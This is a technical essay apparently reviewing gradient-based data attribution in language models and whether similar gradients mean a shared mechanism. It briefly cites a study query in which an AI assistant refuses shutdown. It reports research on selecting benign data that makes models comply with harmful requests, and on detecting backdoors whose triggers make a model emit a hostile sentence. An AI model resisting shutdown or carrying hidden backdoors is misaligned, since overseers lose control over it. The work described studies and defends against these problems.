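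The corrected cosine was near 0.4 for datasets with different tasks but the same class of format, and near zero for datasets with the same task but different classes of format. The 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither averaged −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03.

The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Format also stayed ahead of task at ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo and ten of Pythia, and at each stage of OLMo's later training as an assistant. The pattern therefore does not depend on a particular model or on instruction tuning. However, all the questions were in English, and JSON was the only format in its class.

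Answer length alone doesn't explain the effect. "True" and "B" are equally short, yet answers of these two kinds showed no alignment. The effect also doesn't depend on particular symbols, since A–D and W–Z belong to the same class and aligned well.

### Correcting for noisy gradients

The raw averages would be hard to compare, because gradients vary much more within some datasets than within others. Kim and colleagues use a correction for noisy measurements that Charles Spearman published in 1904. They scale each gradient to length one and treat it as a signal common to its dataset plus noise that is independent for each example. They call the average cosine between the gradients of different examples in a dataset the dataset's *coherence*. The noise cancels on average, so the coherence equals the squared length of the signal.

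Suppose dataset A has a coherence of 0.25 and dataset B has a coherence of 0.16. Their signals then have lengths 0.5 and 0.4. If the two signals pointed in exactly the same direction, an example from A and an example from B would have an average cosine of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the measured average is 0.08, the cosine between the signals is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. In general,

corrected cosine = average cosine between A and B / √(coherence of A × coherence of B)

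The corrected value describes two datasets, not two predictions. In the example, a typical pair of gradients still has a cosine of only 0.08, and an attribution method would use that lower value to score one sample against one query. The correction also treats anything that is not common to the whole dataset as noise, including what only some questions require.

Dividing by a small coherence magnifies errors. If both coherences were 0.01, an error of 0.005 in the average would become 0.5. The values for datasets that share neither task nor format cluster tightly around zero, which suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

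### What an average near zero can hide

The result for the same task in different formats is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it looks. The gradients of examples P and S, introduced near the start, had a cosine of −1 because their targets required opposite corrections, although the model did the same arithmetic on both. If half the pairs in a dataset have a cosine of 1 and half have a cosine of −1, the average is zero even when the model does the same arithmetic on all of them.

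In a hypothetical example, every gradient has length 1 and is the sum of two perpendicular parts, a format part of length 0.6 and a task part of length 0.8. For a given format, the format part always points in the same direction. For a given task, the task part points in one of two opposite directions, depending on which of two equally frequent answers is correct. The format parts of different formats are perpendicular, as are the task parts of different tasks.

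| Pair of examples | Individual cosines | Average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, same format | 1 or −0.28 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Different task, same format | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Same task, different format | 0.64 or −0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The task part is the larger part of every gradient and is the same in both formats, yet the corrected averages suggest that only format matters. The individual cosines reveal the task part because they are far from zero. Reporting the spread of the cosines as well as their average would show whether something similar happened in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

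Attribution methods that average gradients can have the same weakness. Xia and colleagues average the gradients of a target's examples within each subject before comparing them with candidates. For MMLU, each average covers five examples whose correct letters differ. It keeps what the five have in common, such as answering with a letter, and loses some of what distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

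### The formats that LESS selected

Kim and colleagues also used simple rules to label the format of each answer in the selections that Xia and colleagues had released. The rules matched human labels on 27 of 30 examples. For each target, the format most like the target's own was more common among the selected samples than in the pool.

| Target | Format | Share of pool | Enrichment | Implied share of selection |
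|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

The last column, which multiplies the two before it, implies that only about 450 of the 13,533 samples selected for MMLU had letter answers, despite the enrichment. A method that matched only this format would have selected nearly all of the roughly 2,400 in the pool. Long answers made up 68% of the pool, but their share of the MMLU selection was only a fifth of that, so most of the selected samples must have had short or yes/no answers. LESS clearly favoured brief answers for a target with brief answers, but it must also have used other information to choose among them.

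The enrichment figure for BBH depends on the labelling. Under the labelling rules, only 6% of a collection made up of worked reasoning counted as chain of thought. When Kim and colleagues counted the whole collection as chain of thought, the enrichment fell from 2.4 to 1.7.

They accept LESS's gains, because format-matched data often does improve benchmark scores, but they dispute the explanation for those gains.

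### When the format is part of the mechanism

A shared format and a shared mechanism can both explain why two examples have similar gradients. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out the answer, find the option that matches it and output that option's label. A history question and a physics question may need different knowledge for the first step and the same attention heads for the other two.

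Similar gradients for two such questions could therefore correctly indicate a shared mechanism for choosing an option. The alignment between A–D and W–Z fits this idea because the labels differ but the procedure for choosing one is the same. It also fits the simpler explanation that the model is learning to reply with a bare label instead of a sentence. Kim and colleagues did not intervene on any modules, so their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

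Either way, the shared part may not be the part a researcher cares about. A high cosine that came from the final step of selecting a letter would mislead someone who wants to know whether a model uses the same reasoning for algebra and geometry, though it would be relevant to someone studying how models handle multiple choice.

### Influence from pretraining documents

The best evidence that gradients can reflect something more abstract than wording and format comes from studies that score pretraining documents, which have no fixed answer format, and weight gradients by the inverse curvature.

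Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential training sequences had a more abstract connection to the query in larger models. For the query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, the top 20 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings of words with the query. One was a news report about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence came from a novel in which a spacecraft's computer seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These passages share few words with the query and don't resemble a chat with an assistant, so wording and format can't easily explain their scores.

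They do share a theme, the wish to go on living. A shared theme is weaker evidence than a shared mechanism, but it is more than shared surface form. Grosse and colleagues saw sensible patterns for some of the more sophisticated behaviours only in their largest models. This suggests that the result of Kim and colleagues may be limited by model size, since their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

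Even so, the scores were very sensitive to word order. When the key phrases of a training sequence appeared in the opposite order from the query, the influence fell almost to zero. For example, if a query named a country and then its capital, a training sentence that named the capital first would have almost no influence. This may accurately reflect what the model learned rather than being another surface effect, because training on a sentence that names the country first teaches a language model to predict the capital from the country, but not necessarily the country from the capital.

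Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked more directly for shared procedure. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation, and each model received two of these three tasks.

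Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents for each question, then correlated the scores for every pair of questions. Pairs that needed the same procedure with different numbers often had clearly correlated scores, and the relation was strong in three of the four combinations of model and task. Most pairs of factual questions, and pairs of reasoning questions from different tasks, showed no correlation.

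This is closely related to comparing the questions' gradients directly. Let *q* and *r* be the gradients of two questions. A document's score for each question is the dot product of its own gradient with H⁻¹*q* or H⁻¹*r*, apart from the sign. EK-FAC estimates the curvature H from how gradients vary, so if the documents' gradients vary in roughly the same way, then

correlation of the two lists ≈ (*q* · H⁻¹*r*) / √((*q* · H⁻¹*q*) × (*r* · H⁻¹*r*))

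The right-hand side is the curvature-weighted cosine between the two questions' gradients. The 5 million documents act as probes of this similarity.

Questions from the same task also looked alike, so format could have produced the correlations. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and these mostly showed no correlation. After reading individual pairs, they attributed most of the correlation to the procedure and some to the layout of the reasoning steps.

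The highest-scoring documents support this reading. A document that explained or implemented the calculation appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents that contained the answer were common only for factual questions.

| Questions | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, answer found in top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
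| Reasoning, answer found in top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to reasoning steps in documents outside the top 500, so the sample did contain such answers for those questions. However, the sample covered only a small part of the pretraining data, and rarer documents outside it might have scored higher.

These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. Ruis and colleagues compared questions in a nearly constant format, so they could detect differences in procedure. Kim and colleagues changed the format, and its effect outweighed all the others. Ruis and colleagues also scored complete written solutions, which contain many tokens of procedure, whereas Kim and colleagues scored a single letter, which contains almost none. Curvature weighting may matter as well. If many training texts constrain the directions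 associated with a common format, the inverse curvature shrinks gradient components along those directions relative to rarer ones. Running the crossed experiment with curvature-weighted scores and full solutions would test both possibilities.

### Answer length

Length is the simplest surface property that affects gradients. Xia and colleagues averaged the loss over each answer's tokens and found that longer answers had smaller gradient norms. As a rough explanation, they suggest that each token's gradient combines a part common to the whole answer with its own noise, and averaging over many tokens removes most of the noise.

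For example, suppose the common part has length 1 and each token's noise has length 3. A one-token answer then has a gradient of length √(1 + 9) = 3.2, and a 100-token answer has one of length √(1 + 0.09) = 1.04. Dot products with a query vary more for the short answers, so short answers fill both ends of the ranking even if they are no more relevant on average. Xia and colleagues doubt that real tokens are independent, but the prediction matches what they saw:

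| Target | Average length, random | Average length, dot product | Average length, cosine | Score, dot product | Score, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 105 | 11 | 15 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| TydiQA | 105 | 20 | 44 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 105 | 19 | 101 | 37.4 | 41.5 |

Selecting by dot product favored short samples for every target, and on two of the three targets the model did worse than with random data. LESS therefore uses the cosine. With the cosine, the selected samples were short for MMLU, whose answers are letters, and long for BBH, whose answers contain worked steps. The cosine removed the general bias toward short samples, but the selected lengths still followed the target's format.

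### Lists, mathematics and safety

Surface form can also mislead someone who uses gradients to look for dangerous training data. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson searched ordinary instruction data for examples whose gradients were close to those of harmful responses and far from those of safe ones. According to a summary by Reddy and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on 100 of these examples complied with harmful requests more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. None of the chosen examples was harmful, but they were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

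The method used gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response, where a list format first becomes visible and where a refusal would begin. The selection clearly had a causal effect, so the gradients captured something relevant. A list of steps and a harmful answer may both teach the model to start answering immediately, but similar gradients did not indicate similar content in these examples.

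Reddy and colleagues found similar patterns when they removed a fifth of a large instruction dataset to make models safer. Within certain parts of the dataset, their filter removed simple requests to write a Python function 1.7 times as often as the average example, and worked algebra 0.7 times as often. They suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". Length alone does not explain which examples the filter removed. The removed examples were at least 20% shorter in six of the eleven main parts of the data, about the same length in four, and 11% longer in one.

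They also argue that their filter detects more than surface content, because it removed between 8% and 19% of each of three mathematics collections, while a language model judging safety removed about 15% of each. I don't find this convincing, because the language model was judging harmful content, and the collections could differ in format in ways that affect gradients without affecting a safety judgment.

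A second experiment controls for form much better. Models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of such answers with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The table gives the chance that a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 means no signal.

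| Model that computed the gradients | Model that wrote the harmful answers | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The two kinds of code look alike and neither resembles the harmful answers, so format is unlikely to explain Mistral's high values. However, the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones. That alone could change their gradients, and it would also explain why the signal appears only after fine-tuning. In the last row, replacing one model's harmful answers with another's was alone enough to produce a value of 0.247, a clear signal in the wrong direction.

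### Controls for format

The crossed design of Kim and colleagues could become a routine check. Before interpreting a gradient similarity as a shared skill, a researcher can rewrite some of the same questions in other formats and see whether the similarity remains. For a model with 7 billion parameters, measuring all 35 datasets took about one hour on one graphics processor, much less than most attribution work takes.

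Kim and colleagues also recommend comparing gradient methods with format-controlled baselines. Random selection is a poor control for LESS on MMLU because the random samples were seven times as long as the selected ones. A better control would draw random samples with the same mix of formats and lengths as LESS's selection. Plain random selection scored 46.5 on MMLU, and LESS beat it by 3.7 points. If the matched control scored 49.0, for example, similarity in content could explain only 1.2 of those points.

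Changing one part of the method at a time also helps. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compares LESS's gradients with other representations of the same data. It uses the cosine similarity between query and candidate for all of them, so differences in the similarity measure cannot affect the comparison.

### Replacing the query with a concept

A different remedy is to change what the training samples are compared with. A query is one particular text, and its gradient reflects that text's wording as well as the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query's loss with the strength of a *concept direction*, a direction in one layer's activations that tracks a trait such as malice or flattery. If **v** is the direction and **a** is the layer's activation on a test text, the score is

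(gradient of **v** · **a**) · H⁻¹ × (sample gradient)

with the sign chosen so that samples that strengthen the concept score highest.

This replaces the error signal that reaches the layer from the query's answer tokens with the fixed direction **v**, in the earlier factorisation of a gradient into activations and errors. Suppose a layer has one output for malice and another for list formatting, and the likelihood of a malicious answer written as a list would rise fastest if these outputs changed in the proportion (1, 3). Training on a malicious paragraph pushes them by (1, 0), and training on a harmless list pushes them by (0, 1). With the ordinary query, the paragraph scores 1 and the list scores 3. Using the concept direction (1, 0) instead lowers the list's score to 0 and leaves the paragraph's at 1.

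The remedy changes only one side of the comparison. Each training sample still contributes an ordinary loss gradient, which reflects the sample's format, and the test text still affects the score through its activations. The direction may also encode style if the malicious and harmless texts used to find it differed in style.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, ranked the samples by how much they contributed to a trait they call "evil", removed samples from one end of the ranking, and retrained. A language model then rated the retrained model's answers for the trait. On all four datasets, choosing samples by Concept Influence changed the trait more than choosing them by ordinary influence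 functions. For insecure code, training on everything gave a rating of about 1 out of 100, and training on the most influential samples gave about 10.

In one example, the query was a fine-tuned model's answer about taking violent revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions retrieved groups of training samples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence retrieved samples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

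Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster approximations. Both drop the curvature and treat the layer's response to parameter changes as identical for all texts, which leaves only the match between **v** and the change that a training sample would make to the activations. *Projection Difference* estimates this change by comparing the activations for the sample's answer with those for the model's own answer. *Vector Filter* omits the comparison and measures how strongly the sample's answer already activates the concept, so it needs no gradients.

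| Method | Time for 1,000 samples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

These approximations did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the faulty mathematics, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful samples. This fits the idea that it responds to what a text expresses, since a wrong sum does not sound malicious. The gradient methods did better on the mathematics, which is some evidence that gradients contain information about a sample's effect that is not apparent from its content.

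Gradients lost their advantage on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned another model on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better when they kept more than 10%.

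None of these tests varied format independently of the trait. In the opinions dataset, harmless answers often begin by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, while the extreme ones begin with a bold assertion, so a method could separate them by their opening words. Writing both kinds of answer in the same few formats, as Kim and colleagues did with their benchmarks, would show how much of Concept Influence's advantage remains once format no longer differs.

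## Testing whether two predictions use the same mechanism

A gradient describes the loss at a single setting of the weights, and it shrinks almost to zero once the model has learned a prediction well. An alternative is to make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss on each of two predictions changes. If the predictions depend on the same weights in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together.

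### Losses that move together

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use this idea to score training samples. They draw many settings of the weights from a distribution that favours a low training loss and stays near the trained model. The probability of a setting is proportional to

exp(−β × training loss − (γ/2) × squared distance from the trained weights)

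A larger β makes the sampler avoid settings that raise the training loss, and a larger γ keeps it closer to the trained weights. In practice, the sampler takes ordinary training steps, adds random noise to each and pulls the weights back towards their starting point. At every draw, the researchers record the loss on each example. The *Bayesian influence function* is then

influence of a sample = −covariance(loss on the sample, loss on the test example)

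The covariance is positive if the two losses tend to be above their averages at the same draws. Giving the sample more weight in training then makes those draws less likely, which lowers the average test loss, so the formula has a minus sign.

For small movements, each loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement. Near a minimum, the draws form a bell-shaped cloud that is narrow where the training loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. To leading order, this gives

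covariance ≈ (test gradient) · (βH + γI)⁻¹ × (sample gradient)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. In the earlier invented example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, setting β = 1 and γ = 0.1 gives the draws a variance of 0.099 along the first direction and 5 along the second. The test loss then has a covariance of 0.20 with sample A's loss and 5 with sample B's, the same scores as with a damping of 0.1.

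The covariance also includes effects that don't appear in the gradients. Suppose two solved examples both have the loss a²/2, where *a* is the distance of one weight from its trained value. Both gradients are zero at the trained value, so their cosine is undefined, but the two losses are equal at every draw of the weight, so their correlation is 1.

In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found high correlations between the losses on words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between the losses on "3" and "three". These are selected examples, but shared spelling can't explain them. In retraining tests, their method did about as well as the best classical approximations. Its main weakness is the sampling, because the usual guarantees for the sampler may not hold in neural networks and nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and γ, which are part of the definition of the score.

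Adam and colleagues compute the same covariance for any two inputs, including inputs outside the training set, and call the table of all pairs the *loss kernel*. They usually convert the covariances to correlations so that examples whose losses vary a lot don't dominate. The kernel measures whether two predictions are sensitive to the same changes in the weights. It is not fully invariant to weight rescaling, because the pull towards the trained weights is equally strong for all parameters.

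### What zero covariance means

Adam and colleagues prove that the losses on two tasks have zero covariance when the tasks use fully separate mechanisms. This requires that every training example belong to one of the two tasks, and that the weights divide into two sets, one for each task, so that the loss on a task depends only on its own set. The training loss and the distance penalty then each split into two parts with no weights in common. The sampler therefore draws the two sets of weights independently, so the losses that depend on them have zero covariance.

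They doubt that deep networks meet these conditions exactly, because single neurons often serve several functions. The mechanisms might separate only after a change of coordinates.

The losses of two predictions can have zero covariance even when both predictions depend on the same weights. Suppose two weights differ from their trained values by *a* and *b*, which are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Prediction X has the loss (a + b)²/2 and prediction Y has the loss (a − b)²/2. Because a + b and a − b are independent, the covariance of the two losses is zero.

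A nonzero covariance doesn't establish a shared mechanism either. Suppose X depends only on *a* and Y only on *b*, but the training data contain a third example with the loss (a + b)²/2. Raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so the sampler tends to move them in opposite directions. With β = γ = 1 and no other training data, the losses of X and Y have a correlation of −0.5 to first order, even though the two predictions share no weights. The theorem excludes this case because the third example belongs to neither task. A language model's training corpus presumably contains many such examples.

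### Arithmetic and image labels

To test the prediction, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97. They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the correlations showed one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small one for dividing zero by another number, where the answer is always zero.

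However, the addition and division tasks shared no input tokens, so they used different rows of the embedding table whatever the rest of the network did. The kernel could have separated them by token, by mechanism or by both. Adam and colleagues also say that they don't understand the network well enough to know whether its two mechanisms meet the theorem's conditions. A more informative test would use the same number tokens for both tasks and mark the operation with a single symbol.

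Shared answers can affect the kernel as strongly as they affect gradients. In an image classifier, noise in the output weights raised or lowered the losses of all images with the same label together. Ten sampling steps were enough to recover the labels perfectly even on an untrained network, which has no learned mechanism. Adam and colleagues therefore remove the links between images with the same label when they draw maps of images.

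The choice of γ also affects which images count as neighbours. In the image classifier Inception-v1, images of similar colour were neighbours at low γ, while images from related categories, such as different kinds of animal, tended to be neighbours at high γ. A claim that the network treats two images alike therefore has to include the size of the perturbations.

Another experiment controlled for appearance better by giving 1,000 randomly chosen training images wrong labels, which Inception-v1 had to memorise. The images formed a separate cluster, and their losses varied about twice as much as those of other images (2.14 against 1.11). Because they were chosen at random, their appearance can't explain the cluster. But each wrong label is a separate exception to learn, so the cluster may group predictions that are equally fragile rather than predictions made by the same computation.

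### Detecting anomalous mechanisms

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses influence as a measure of mechanistic similarity. The aim is to flag outputs that a model produces in an abnormal way, even if the outputs look normal. The main test case is the *backdoor*, a behaviour that an attacker trains a model to produce when the input contains a trigger. For example, a classifier might answer "airplane" for any photograph overlaid with a faint pattern.

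The method needs a set of trusted inputs that the model processes normally. For a new input, it computes the loss on the model's own answer, since the correct answer is unknown, using weights sampled as before. The score is the average correlation between this loss and the losses on the trusted inputs. For images, one variant averages within each class and keeps the highest value, because a normal picture of a dog only needs to resemble other dog pictures. A low score marks the input as anomalous.

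Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors should score low because of the curvature of the loss. Small changes along sharp directions of weight space harm normal predictions, so a backdoor that relied on these directions would reduce normal accuracy and be noticed. A hidden backdoor should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. The curvature weighting has no terms that mix different directions, so the weighted product of a purely sharp gradient and a purely flat one is zero.

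Real gradients have components in both kinds of direction, and the weighting magnifies those in the flat directions. In an invented example with the earlier variances of 0.099 and 5, a trusted input has the gradient (10, 1), a normal new input has (10, −1) and a backdoored input has (0, 1). The plain cosine with the trusted input is 0.98 for the normal input and 0.10 for the backdoored one. The weighting changes these values to 0.33 and 0.58, so the method would flag the normal input instead of the backdoored one. Whether the argument works therefore depends on how the gradients are distributed.

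This was tested in a network with about 12,500 parameters that classified small images of digits. Covering 90% of the squared gradient length took the 208 sharpest directions for normal inputs and the 1,605 sharpest for backdoored inputs, so the gradients were distributed as predicted. The condition for successful detection is that a certain ratio exceeds 1, which it did by a small margin, at 1.15.

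The method worked well on larger models from BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with known backdoors. The benchmark's effectiveness rating rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best variant averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The other two variants scored 0.89 and 0.91, so the lead doesn't depend on choosing the best variant. However, the detectors' thresholds were set to maximise the rating, which a user without labelled attacks could not do.

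In language models, the comparison was with detectors that look for unusual activations. For Gemma 2 2B, the table gives the chance that a random backdoored prompt looks more anomalous than a random normal one. Each backdoor makes the model reply with a fixed hostile sentence.

| What activates the backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
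| A biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with activations trained to look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The influence method took about 12 seconds per prompt, against 0.1 seconds for the other detectors.

### Mechanism or unusual input

These results show that the method detects backdoors, but not that it does so by detecting a different mechanism. Every backdoored image contains the trigger pattern, and every backdoored prompt in the table leads to the same hostile sentence. The method computes the loss on that sentence, so it could separate backdoored prompts from the others by the output text alone.

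It also responds to inputs that are merely unfamiliar, even though a classifier may process them with the same modules as familiar ones. On a standard benchmark for detecting images unlike the training data, it was competitive with specialised methods, though usually not better.

When Lyons Keenan and colleagues contaminated 5% of the trusted set with images containing the backdoor's own trigger, the score of the class-based variant fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contaminating the set with images containing a different attack's trigger had no effect. These results suggest that the method detects shared mechanisms, but a detector of visual patterns could have behaved the same way, because the two triggers also look different.

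The test with two characters has a similar problem. A language model judged sums as true or false, following the correct rule for "Alice" and a rule that adds one to the first digit for "Bob". With only Alice's sums in the trusted set, the method identified Bob's perfectly. The output can't explain this, because the answers were "True" or "False" for both characters. But the prompt names the character, so the method may have detected the name instead of the rule. A third character who follows Alice's rule would help distinguish these explanations. If the method flagged that character's sums too, it would be detecting the name.

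For backdoors, the equivalent control is to show the trigger to a model that never learned to respond to it. The experiments don't include this control, but they produced data close to it. Early in the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only 48% of the prompts containing the trigger activated the backdoor. The evaluation excluded the rest, although comparing the two groups would have shown how much of the signal came from the trigger itself.

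### Overlapping circuits

Interventions test more directly which modules a prediction needs. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and the other five required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. They tested whether the tasks about form share a mechanism that the others don't use, as some neuroscientists believe they do in the human brain.

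For each task, they ranked the connections between modules by attribution patching with integrated gradients. The task's circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried values from a contrasting prompt. The ranking estimates each connection's effect from gradients, while the second step intervenes on the model and measures the result. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

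| Pair of tasks | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Median of all pairs | 0.11 |
| Median of pairs about linguistic form | 0.15 |
| Tracking a giver, an object's colour or a box's contents (average) | 0.27 |
| Country to capital, and capital to country | 0.43 |

Two nearly identical tasks have the highest overlap, which is reassuring, but even they share fewer than half of their connections. Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the connections and the one for coloured objects 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

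Two random circuits that each contain 2% of a model's connections have an expected overlap of about 0.01. An overlap of 0.11 is far above that, but it isn't good evidence of a shared mechanism, because every circuit contained every MLP block. Hanna and colleagues describe a "backbone" of MLP blocks that runs through the whole network and serves all the tasks. Removing the connections common to all the tasks at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median overlap only to 0.10.

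Hanna and colleagues also measured *cross-task faithfulness*, which is how much of the performance on one task another task's circuit recovers. The medians were 0.11 between different tasks about form and 0.14 between different tasks of the other kind, but 0.01 or 0.05 across the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. Clustering by this measure separated the two groups, but clustering by overlap did not. The measures can disagree because overlap counts all connections equally, while faithfulness depends mostly on the important ones. Hanna and colleagues consider both valid. I would give cross-task faithfulness more weight for a claim about mechanism, but values this low mean that even within a group, one task's circuit usually performs another task badly.

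### The clock and the pizza

Neither measure describes what the shared modules compute. Researchers can check what they compute only where the candidate algorithms are known, as in small networks that learn modular addition.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Many of these networks represent each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. Adding angles requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two points, which attention can do.

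The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15° and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30°, which is again the answer 1. This needs only absolute values, which an MLP block can easily produce. The method is unreliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite, because the midpoint then lies close to the centre. On a 12-hour face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre but have different answers. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

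The pizza and clock algorithms produce different gradients. Zhong and colleagues took the gradient of an answer's raw score with respect to the embedding of each input number, then computed the cosine similarity between the two gradients. In the pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are identical and their similarity is 1. In the clock algorithm, the gradient for each number depends on the other number. For a single circle, the similarity equals the cosine of the angle between the two numbers' points. This is −0.87 for 10 and 3, and it averages zero over all pairs.

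| Measure | Network with constant attention | Network with learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient cosine | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The second measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the difference between the inputs, as expected under the pizza algorithm, and higher otherwise. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network uses the pizza algorithm and the second uses the clock. They treat distance irrelevance as the deciding measure and use the gradient cosine only to rule out the clock, since other algorithms could also have symmetric gradients.

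This use of gradients differs from comparing the weight gradients of two predictions. The researchers knew two candidate algorithms and derived what each implied for a particular gradient. A cosine of 0.33 would mean little without those candidates, and it is ambiguous even with them because an ideal clock would average about zero.

Later work disputes that the two networks differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges low-level differences but finds the same general strategy in both. Each group of neurons favours answers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out one answer. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, goes further. It examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in both kinds of network,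 including the original released models. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons, and the points formed the filled disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. Neurons in the supposed clock network also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a pattern thought to be distinctive of the pizza algorithm.

Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs had very similar distributions of neurons, with a small but statistically significant difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

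Their evidence about what enters the MLP block is strong and makes a pure clock unlikely. But the released models still differ in distance irrelevance, which concerns the output, and two networks could process the same kind of representation differently. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also points out that Zhong and colleagues treated the MLP block as a black box at the doubling step. They checked its outputs for every possible input without explaining how it produced them. The networks appear to share a general strategy, but their output scores differ measurably, so whether they share a mechanism depends on the level of description.

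### A test on one pair of predictions

Suppose a high gradient cosine or loss correlation suggests that a language model uses the same mechanism to continue "3, 4, 5" with "6" and "March, April, May" with "June". The following procedure tests whether the model uses the same modules to find the next member of each sequence. All results are invented.

**Separate surface from task.** Two more prompts complete a crossed design like the one that Kim, Jung and colleagues used for answer formats. "3, 6, 3, 6, 3" also leads to "6", and "March, June, March, June, March" also leads to "June", but both require repetition instead of counting. The first comparison is between gradients:

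| Compared with counting in numerals | What is shared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating numerals | Symbols and answer | 0.55 |
| Counting in months | Task | 0.25 |
| Repeating months | Neither | 0.05 |

The symbols and answer affect the cosine more than the task does here, but sharing the task still raises it from 0.05 to 0.25, which justifies an intervention. Each row should show the mean and spread over many prompts with different starting points, because opposite values can cancel in the mean.

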